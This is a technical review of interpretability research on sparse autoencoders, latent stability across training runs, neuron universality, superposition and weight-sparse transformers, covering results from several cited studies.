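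The soft-frozen version is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with another direction that training favours. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature in Gemma's residual stream would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. Soft-frozen latents can therefore learn a lot about the network's features, although they cannot match them closely. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves much less room to learn, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the concept score to 0.64.

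This restriction was chosen because explained variance in one ordinary dictionary had already reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Much of the reconstruction quality may therefore come from learning how to combine nearly random directions.

Freezing a random decoder is a weak control for description scores, because the encoder determines when a latent fires and can still learn to activate it on, say, expressions of kindness. With a frozen random encoder, which is a stricter test, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Ordinary dictionaries score much higher, about 0.9 on average, but the result still means that a random pattern of activity can often look meaningful.

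The ordinary dictionaries were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, at identifying concepts in 21, and at editing in 20. With only three training runs per dictionary, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders, which fits these numbers. Training does improve most of the usual scores, but by so little that a good score alone cannot show that a dictionary has found the network's features.

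### Which scores separate trained from random

The size of the difference varies enormously from one score to another:

| Score | Trained | Random | What was random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions, Gemma | 0.90 | 0.87 | decoder directions, in part |
| Identifying concepts with one latent, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.69 | decoder directions |
| Explained variance, Gemma | 0.85 | 0.79 | decoder directions, in part |
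| Coverage of board properties, chess | 0.48 | 0.11 | network weights |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.85 | 0.01 | network weights |
| Concepts detectable from signs, Gemma | 175 of 175 | 0 of 175 | network weights |

The kind of null model does not explain this pattern, because the fuzzing comparison for Pythia also used networks with random weights, and their scores hardly differed from those of the trained networks. The scores in the lower half of the table depend on information that a single token does not reveal, such as the current position on a board or a meaning shared by dozens of words. Fuzzing and detection, by contrast, give full credit for any regularity that a description can capture, including the presence of a particular token.

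The more demanding scores require someone to list the right answers in advance. This is easy for chess, but no such list exists for everything a language model represents. A network could do well on 175 chosen concepts and still contain many others that the method misses. Token entropy needs no list, but it only helps alongside a description score, since noise also produces high entropy.

The controls also limit what we can conclude from surveys of sparse autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues compared their latents with neurons from the same trained model. This comparison is good evidence that latents are easier to describe than neurons, but it doesn't show how much of that clarity came from training, because a random network of the same size might also have produced latents with clear descriptions. The latents that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images are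 much harder to explain without training, since no single token appears in all those inputs.

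## Whether the same features return when training is repeated

Researchers can also check a dictionary without a list of known features by training it again from another random seed and seeing which latents return. A feature that belongs to the network should not depend on the autoencoder's random starting values, so a latent that appears in only one run needs another explanation. The published share of latents that return ranges from 3% to 94%, depending on the network, the dictionary and the rule for counting a match.

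### How to match two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so researchers have to pair them up before comparing two runs. Even if both runs learned exactly the same directions, latent 17 in one dictionary might be latent 9,204 in the other. Researchers usually compare the latents' decoder directions by cosine similarity and require at least 0.7, an angle of at most 46 degrees.

Such close matches almost never happen by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2, the one closest to a given latent would typically have a similarity of about 0.14. But 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two latents the same, because two latents that both match a third could be perpendicular to each other.

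There are two common ways to form the pairs. Best matching takes each latent in one dictionary and finds the most similar latent in the other. One-to-one pairing allows each latent only one partner and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. If two latents are close to the same latent in the other dictionary, best matching counts both as having returned, while one-to-one pairing has to match one of them to a different latent. In practice the two methods mostly agree.

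*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores: the average similarity of the best matches, the share of latents whose best match has a similarity above 0.7, and the share whose encoder weights also match, with the same partner as the decoder weights. The third score is the strictest. It includes the encoder because a latent could keep its output direction and still respond to different text.

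### Nine dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the strictest matching rule. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for one MLP block of Pythia-160M on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They found counterparts for 42% of the latents. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

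They then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of returning in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So some latents must return in most runs and others almost never.

Dictionaries trained with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even with a similar number of active latents. Overlap between training runs fell when the dictionary was larger or had more active latents per token, and it rose with longer training. Earlier work had found more than 90% overlap for GPT-2, but with smaller dictionaries and without TopK.

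Latents that returned in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some that never returned were also easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for detection. The other dictionary had no close match for it. The latent it was paired with had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words.

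### The probability that a latent returns

Nine runs show that latents differ in stability, but they give only a rough estimate for each one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a best match of at least 0.7:

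reappearance probability ≈ (dictionaries with a match) / 95

The average was about 0.75. A latent counts as stable if its estimate is at least 0.95, which requires 91 matches, and as unstable if it is at most 0.05, which allows no more than four. Fifty-two percent of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% fell in between.

The type of autoencoder made a large difference:

| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
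|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |

The L1 dictionary was much more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

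Stable latents also had more influence. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off either a set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, since unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction and made the model's predictions only slightly worse, while removing the stable ones did far more damage. This comparison adjusts for how often latents fire but not for how strongly, and some stable latents have very large activations, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

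The descriptions of unstable and stable latents also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent fired on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

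Stability also separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable and most were unstable over a wide range of similarity cut-offs, although many still had high description scores.

### What varies between runs

A stability score only measures robustness to the things that change from one run to the next. Archetypal autoencoders, which tie their latents to typical points in the data, had seemed unusually stable, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that the stability came from starting every run at the same cluster centres. It removed the archetypal constraint and started an ordinary TopK autoencoder from the same centres in every run. On Pythia-160M, this autoencoder had an instability score of 0.112 (lower is more stable), compared with 0.170 for the archetypal version and 0.200 for an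 ordinary autoencoder with random starts.

According to Paulo and Belrose, every dictionary in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, so comparisons within the collection may overstate how well latents agree. In their own experiments, Paulo and Belrose changed the seed but kept the training data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Changing the order too would probably make fewer latents return.

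### A plane whose directions do not return

When a latent fails to return, the new dictionary may have missed that part of the activations, or it may have divided the same part differently. Gerasimov and colleagues checked for the second possibility by treating all the unstable latents in a run as a group. The main directions of one run's group accounted for most of the variation in other runs' groups, nearly as much as those groups' own main directions did. So the unstable latents covered much the same region in each run, even though the individual latents changed.

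The unstable latents effectively filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the squared length of an average vector, so the agreement between runs has to be judged against that baseline.

To show how a region can return without its directions, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each feature in the plane was a mixture of the same two vectors:

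wᵢ = aᵢv₁ + bᵢv₂

Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features chosen at random. In about half of the examples, at least two of these features came from the plane. If two such features have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, their sum points halfway between them and has length 1.73, so a single latent in that direction can reconstruct both. This frees one of the autoencoder's eight active latents for something else. Many different sets of directions can reproduce the points in the plane about equally well, and the seed influences which set the autoencoder learns.

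The features outside the plane don't allow this exchange, because no other small group of planted directions adds up to the same vector. They returned in nearly every run and closely matched the planted directions. The latents for the plane returned only about 25% of the time and matched the planted directions poorly, but the space they covered was still clearly more similar between runs than expected by chance.

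The runs recovered the plane only approximately. If each run had placed 20 latents exactly in the plane, nearly all of them would have returned, because a plane has only two dimensions and another run would almost always have a latent within 46 degrees. The low return rate suggests many of these latents also contained parts of other features. Gerasimov and colleagues present the model as one way instability can arise and do not claim it explains every unstable latent in a language model.

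*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dictionary is unique under certain conditions, the main one being that no two different combinations of at most k latents produce the same vector. If this holds and the data covers enough combinations, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly with k active latents are the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. Three or more features in a plane break the main condition because any three of them are linearly dependent. The guarantee also doesn't apply directly to real dictionaries, because they leave some reconstruction error.

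In a small test with 16 planted features, Song and colleagues found that TopK latents had an average similarity of 0.97 to the planted directions, compared with 0.63 for an L1 dictionary. In language models, however, L1 dictionaries are more stable than TopK ones. One difference is that the researchers set k to the true number of active features in the test, whereas nobody knows that number for a language model.

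### Predicting stability from one run

Training 96 dictionaries is too expensive for most purposes. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which latents would return. They trained TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents for Pythia-70m from three seeds, and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After a billion training tokens, the results depended strongly on k, the number of active latents per token:

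| k | Stable latents | Latents that fired at least 100 times in the test sample |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 97.3% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 89.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 21.4% |

Most of the latents at k = 256 were dead, but this explains only part of the drop, because only about 16% of the latents that fired often enough were stable. Sparsity could make a dictionary unique, but a code with 256 active latents is hardly sparse when the residual stream of Pythia-70m has only 512 dimensions.

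Lim and colleagues used a simple classifier to tell stable latents from unstable ones, based on six measurements of each latent, such as how often and how strongly it fired. At k = 64 the classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.869, meaning it would rank a random stable latent above a random unstable one about 87% of the time. Firing frequency alone gave an AUROC of 0.610. The comparison left out latents that returned in only one of the other two runs, which would probably have been harder to classify.

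The best single predictor of whether a latent would return was crowding, with an AUROC of 0.816. Crowding is the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to return. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a crowded region would give the autoencoder more freedom to choose its directions.

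Some matches could have been false, since a latent in a crowded region might lie within 46 degrees of an unrelated direction. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when the paired latents fired. Across tokens, the activations of stable latents and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with a median of at most 0.03 for the second-best matches. The stable latents were therefore responding to the same text in different runs. This does not show what happened to the unmatched latents, which are the main subject of Gerasimov and colleagues' account.

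The classifier also worked on other networks without any new stability labels, once Lim and colleagues rescaled the measurements to suit each network. It scored 0.819 on Pythia-410m and 0.772 on GPT-2. With the original scaling, it scored 0.414 on GPT-2, which is worse than chance.

### Why 30%, 64% and 75% are different quantities

The main results measure different things:

| Work | Result | What it measures | Dictionary |
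|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 30% | latents with a counterpart in one other run, by encoder and decoder | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents |
| Lim and colleagues | 64% | latents with a match in both of two other runs | Pythia-70m, 8,192 latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 75% | average chance of a match in one other run | GPT-2, 16,384 latents |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 52% | latents with a match in at least 95% of other runs | GPT-2, 16,384 latents |

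A single dictionary could produce three of these figures, or close to them. Suppose half of its latents return in every run and each of the others returns in a random half of the runs. The average chance of a match is then 75%. The share that match in both of two other runs is 62.5%, because a quarter of the less stable half match twice by luck, and the share that match in at least 91 of 95 runs is 50%. Lim and colleagues also tested GPT-2, at a neighbouring layer, and found 57% stable by their rule, so the two papers may not disagree much.

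The 30% is harder to reconcile with the others. It comes from comparing pairs of runs, so it is best compared with the 75%, which is much higher. Paulo and Belrose required the encoders to match, which may explain some of the difference. They also used a dictionary eight times as large, a different network and the output of an MLP block instead of the residual stream. They found that larger dictionaries overlap less, but Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. For instance, quadrupling the dictionary lowered the stable share from 65% to 59% in Gemma-2 2B at layer 7 but raised it from 34% to 39% in GPT-2 at layer 4.

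Song and colleagues report a figure of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language models and conclude that high consistency is achievable. This figure is the average similarity between latents and their partners, not the share of latents that return. It would be 0.80 if every latent had a partner with a similarity of 0.8, or if 80% of latents returned exactly and the rest had partners with a similarity of 0. If latents count as returning when their similarity is above 0.7, 100% would return in the first case and 80% in the second.

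### Dictionaries of different sizes

Changing only the seed is a mild test, because researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature can be divided further).

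One study compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents (43%) had no match in the smaller one with a similarity above 0.7. Between dictionaries of the same size trained with different seeds, 94% of latents had a match, so the seed was a minor factor here. One of the unmatched latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3.

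Leask and colleagues inserted such latents one at a time into the smaller dictionary to find out whether they carried new information. Those without a close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so that dictionary had been incomplete. The others tended to worsen it, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

Larger dictionaries capture some features that smaller ones miss, but they also combine features that smaller ones represent separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents uses two for a blue square, one for the colour and one for the shape. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty is lower with nine latents, even though six are enough to describe every combination.

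Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent probably contains something that these parts leave out.

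Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. They leave open whether some other method could find a canonical set.

### Neurons in separately trained networks

All these comparisons keep the network fixed. Retraining the network is a stronger test, because it can show whether a feature depends on one particular training run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron, they found the neuron in every other model whose activations correlated best with its own over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5 across the other models.

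In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal, meaning that similar neurons appeared when training was repeated. In GPT-2 small, 4.2% did. The universal neurons usually had clear meanings; one fired when the previous token contained a comma, and another fired in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) later found that such neurons appear early in training, that more than 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

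These percentages are far below Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. The networks and methods differ, but both results could hold for the same network, because two models might divide the same subject differently among their neurons even if every neuron is easy to describe.

### Shared feature spaces

Two networks could also arrange their features similarly even if few of the features match exactly. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this in pairs of language models. They paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated best with it. They measured how similarly the decoder directions of the paired latents were arranged in the two models, using a score that ignores rotations.

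For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for latents paired at random. Groups of latents about one subject also had similar arrangements. In two Pythia models, latents for emotions scored 0.83 and random pairings of the same latents scored 0.15.

However, the scores cover only some of the latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no important token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. The result supports the claim that different models share part of their feature spaces, but it does not show that the spaces as a whole are alike.

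A low score between two networks may also reflect poor dictionaries instead of a real difference between the networks. Two dictionaries trained on the same Pythia-70m network from different seeds scored only 0.376 on average at matching layers, lower than the score for the two Gemma models. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data used to train those dictionaries.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

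In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. Their evidence was that larger models scored higher on measures of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that a model's size can by itself raise some similarity scores. Centered kernel alignment, a common measure of overall similarity, gives higher values for unrelated representations when they have many dimensions and are compared on few inputs. Deeper models also have more chances of a high score, because they have more pairs of layers to compare and researchers usually report the best pair.

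They corrected for this by shuffling the data so that each image was compared with the wrong caption. Repeating the whole analysis on many shuffles, including the search for the best pair of layers, shows what scores are possible without any real relationship. If τ is the value that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, then a real score s above τ becomes

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

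and any lower score becomes 0. A raw score of 0.5 would shrink to 0.17 if τ were 0.4.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. It lowered the correlation between centered kernel alignment and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. Another score, which checks whether an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also its nearest neighbours in the other, kept a correlation with capability near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, they increasingly matched the vision models in which inputs were close to each other, but not in the distances between them.

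Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one without refuting it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *From Plato to Aristotle* by ranking the ways two representations can agree. The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from a weak form of agreement, but the hypothesis itself is about a very strong form.

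Even if the strong form were true, two networks could have few individual neurons that correspond. Rotating a layer's activations changes the neurons but not the distances between inputs, so the networks could still agree completely on which inputs are similar.

### Artefacts or alternative descriptions

Researchers explain why some latents are unstable in two ways. The first is that unstable latents are artefacts of the autoencoder's starting values. They fire less often than stable ones, have little effect on the model's predictions and often respond to fragments of words. Training an autoencoder on a random network produces many of them. If they are artefacts, a researcher could discard them and lose very little.

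On the other reading, different dictionaries give different but valid descriptions of the same region, as one map might divide a country by language and another by climate. Paulo and Belrose lean this way. They describe a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses. This reading fits the finding that unstable latents share a region across runs, and it explains why latents that never return can still have clear descriptions.

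Each reading may be right about some latents. The weak effect of removing unstable latents does not rule out the second reading, because a region can be unimportant to the model and still allow several valid descriptions. A more direct test would match a latent that fails to return with the group of latents covering the same direction in another dictionary, then check whether changing the latent has the same effect on the model as changing the group. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that even for the latents that do return, they have shown similar activity but not the same causal role.

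An experiment with pooled dictionaries gives some support to the second reading. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that returned most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, and its average description score was slightly higher (0.850 against 0.818). But the further training moved some latents towards directions that return less often. Since the training rewards better reconstruction, those less stable directions probably captured something real about the activations.

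## Experiments on what makes a network easier to read

Changing the random seed shows how much of a network's structure is due to chance. Other experiments change the architecture, training data, size or training method, and measure how many of the network's parts a person can describe. If one of these changes reliably produced clearer parts, a low success rate in an older network might only reflect how that network was built. Few of these experiments changed only one factor, and even fewer used large language models.

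### SoLU

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic replaced the activation function in the MLP blocks of their language models with the softmax linear unit (SoLU). Each neuron computes its total xᵢ as usual, but the result then depends on the other neurons in the layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(xₙ))

If four neurons have totals of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first one outputs about 3.48 and the others about 0.04 each. If all four totals were 1, each neuron would output 0.25. A strongly active neuron therefore suppresses the rest, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons.

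Raters looked at about 20 passages for each neuron and recorded whether they could quickly form a clear hypothesis about it. They judged 60 ordinary neurons and 60 SoLU neurons at each of five model sizes, without knowing which were which. They quickly formed a clear hypothesis for 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons. With 300 neurons of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

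With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a whole activation vector to a standard size, restored nearly all of the lost performance. The final comparison was therefore between models of roughly equal size and performance.

The LayerNorm may also have let the model keep some features in a less visible form. When no neuron in a layer is strongly active, all the outputs are small, and the LayerNorm scales them up. A feature spread thinly over many neurons could then affect the model's predictions, but someone who studied only strong activations would miss it. Although SoLU made more neurons describable, it may have made the remaining features harder to find.

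The largest model had 50 billion parameters, so this is one of the few results here from a large language model. The researchers saw the lost performance as moderate evidence for superposition. If a network benefits from storing more features than it has neurons, it should perform worse when discouraged from doing so. But a new activation function can also hurt performance in other ways, such as by making training harder.

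### Superposition in toy models

The clearest evidence that networks can learn superposition comes from models small enough to inspect completely. In the *Toy Models* paper, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then rebuild them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

"Toy Models of Superposition" controlled how often each of five features was present and how much each one counted towards the loss. When features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As features became rarer, it stored four of them, arranged as two pairs with opposite directions, and then all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more than two features.

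The earlier example of two features sharing a single number shows why rarity matters, because that code fails only when both features are present. This is still true if each feature, when present, is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. If each is present with probability p, storing the difference between them gives a mean squared error of p²/3, while storing one feature and guessing the average for the other gives p/3 − p²/4. Superposition therefore has the lower error whenever p is below 4/7.

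In another toy experiment, a network had to compute the absolute value of many inputs with a hidden layer too small to give each input its own neurons. When inputs were usually nonzero, each neuron processed one input. As nonzero inputs became rarer, more neurons processed several unrelated inputs.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are rare and the network has too few neurons to represent each one separately. But the features in these experiments were independent, so the networks had no related features to merge. An image network that runs short of neurons can instead use one neuron for both cars and trucks and stop distinguishing between them.

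### Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1

Cammarata argues that this second option describes real image networks, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network in which one neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts. In this account, architectural problems overloaded the later layers, and weak tools made the neurons look more muddled than they were.

The main evidence is a retraining experiment. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. Cammarata retrained it with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and 99–100% of last-layer neurons were then easily interpretable. Better tools can't account for the whole difference, because the original architecture still produced messy deep layers when Cammarata retrained it.

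Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific kinds. If networks combined unrelated things whenever they lacked capacity, the small versions should have been the hardest to read.

Neurons in the last layer may be unusually easy to describe because they feed directly into a classifier with a fixed list of categories, which are themselves easy to describe. A language model's outputs are tokens, which are less convenient as a list of concepts. However, Cammarata describes the whole network, including the earlier layers, as broadly legible.

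### The famous polysemantic cases

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, describes how Cammarata's team reexamined the classic examples. Researchers used to study image neurons mainly through feature visualization, which starts from noise and adjusts an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting image can contain details that raise the activation without showing what the neuron normally detects. InceptionV1's training images include many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur tend to appear in its visualizations.

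The team constrained these images to activate the network as real photographs do, and looked at what made the cat-and-car neuron respond negatively as well as positively. The neuron responded positively to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and the spray from a fireboat, and negatively to round shapes. This suggests that it responds to both cats and cars because they have a shape in common.

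The other classic case was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. Chris Olah and Cammarata had presented it as an example of superposition, in which the network stored the car feature among unrelated neurons for a later layer to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later layer reads that combination of neurons. The dog neurons reportedly detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, which is useful for recognising both dogs and cars.

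Cammarata adds that the original researchers showed only this circuit, and knows of no other published example. The lack of other examples is weaker evidence than the reanalysis, because few researchers have traced individual image circuits in this much detail.

### Ten neurons in place of 480

In a more direct test described by 高, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass the ten neurons. All ten were interpretable but had broader functions than the original neurons. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

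This result fits Cammarata's account well, but it is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because superposition has limits too. A rule of thumb for recovering sparse signals is that storing m possible features, k of which are present at once, takes at least about k · ln(m/k) dimensions. If 5 of 480 features were present at a typical spot in an image, the layer would need about 23 dimensions (5 × ln 96). It had only ten neurons, so the network would have to lose distinctions under either theory. Cutting the layer to 100 neurons would be a better test, since superposition could then preserve distinctions that merging would lose.

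*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. These detectors filled gaps in the range of angles that the single neurons covered. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into latents with narrower meanings.

These extra detectors don't necessarily mean that the network uses superposition. If one neuron responds most to curves at 0 degrees and another to curves at 45 degrees, a curve at 22 degrees will activate both moderately. An autoencoder can give that pattern its own latent even though the network has only two detectors with overlapping ranges. Ablating the new latent wouldn't show whether the network uses superposition, because the network would use the pattern either way. A better test would be whether a later layer responds to the combination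 differently from how it responds to the two neurons separately.

In Cammarata's experiments, sparse autoencoder latents also reportedly responded to a range of inputs several times as broad as the original neurons did. In the blinded ratings of language models, by contrast, people found latents far easier to describe than neurons. The two results come from different kinds of network, and a broader latent isn't necessarily harder to describe. For example, a latent for all vehicles would be broader than a neuron for vans, but no harder to describe.

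### Superposition outside the neurons

The argument about InceptionV1 concerns neurons, so superposition could still be common elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes that when a transformer is close to full capacity, its residual stream stores extra features in overlapping directions, but its MLP neurons don't.

The residual stream needs compression more than an MLP block does, because it has fewer dimensions than a single block has neurons, yet must carry information from every earlier block. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more capacity than superposition saved. A Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into parts produced fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If each part performs one job, the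 network has enough neurons, but the count could also be low because the method missed rare parts.

Even if every neuron were perfectly clear, superposition in the residual stream would complicate explanations. Many parts of the network read from and write to this relatively small space, which creates apparent connections between parts that have no useful interaction. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, discusses these connections as interference weights. A researcher who examined only the weights could see a strong link between two neurons that are never active together on real text.

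The toy models show that superposition can occur, but the retrained InceptionV1 shows that some of the most famous supposed examples of superposition have another explanation. Cammarata's work extends the case for readable neurons to language models, but it doesn't repeat the InceptionV1 experiment. The audit of Qwen3-32B and the measurements by Tigges and colleagues examined models after training. Nobody has yet shown that changing one part of a large language model's architecture turns mostly unreadable neurons into readable ones.

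### Transformers with few connections

Superposition is harder if each neuron can connect to only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also kept about one activation in four, a much milder restriction.

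To test the models, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else fixed at its average activation. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

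The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code, though the sparse model could be much wider. Removing the circuits severely damaged the sparse models' performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

In one model, the circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP block produces one signal that marks a quotation mark and another that gives its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues chose three such circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. Because of how they were chosen, these examples can't be used to estimate how often circuits are this clear.

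Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so the same number of brackets produces a weaker signal in a longer text. For example, two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, while one among 10 gives 0.1. Gao and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that the full model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a related method.

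Not all circuits were this clear. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other things. Even the bracket circuit would have been hard to trace without knowing the task beforehand. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components omitted from the simplified account have another 1,217.

### The cost of sparse weights

The sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as similarly capable dense models. For a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the models wider with the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect models of this kind ever to be as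 efficient as dense ones.

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one, training it together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. After the bridge translated this change, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They describe the results as preliminary, and both tests used small four-layer models.

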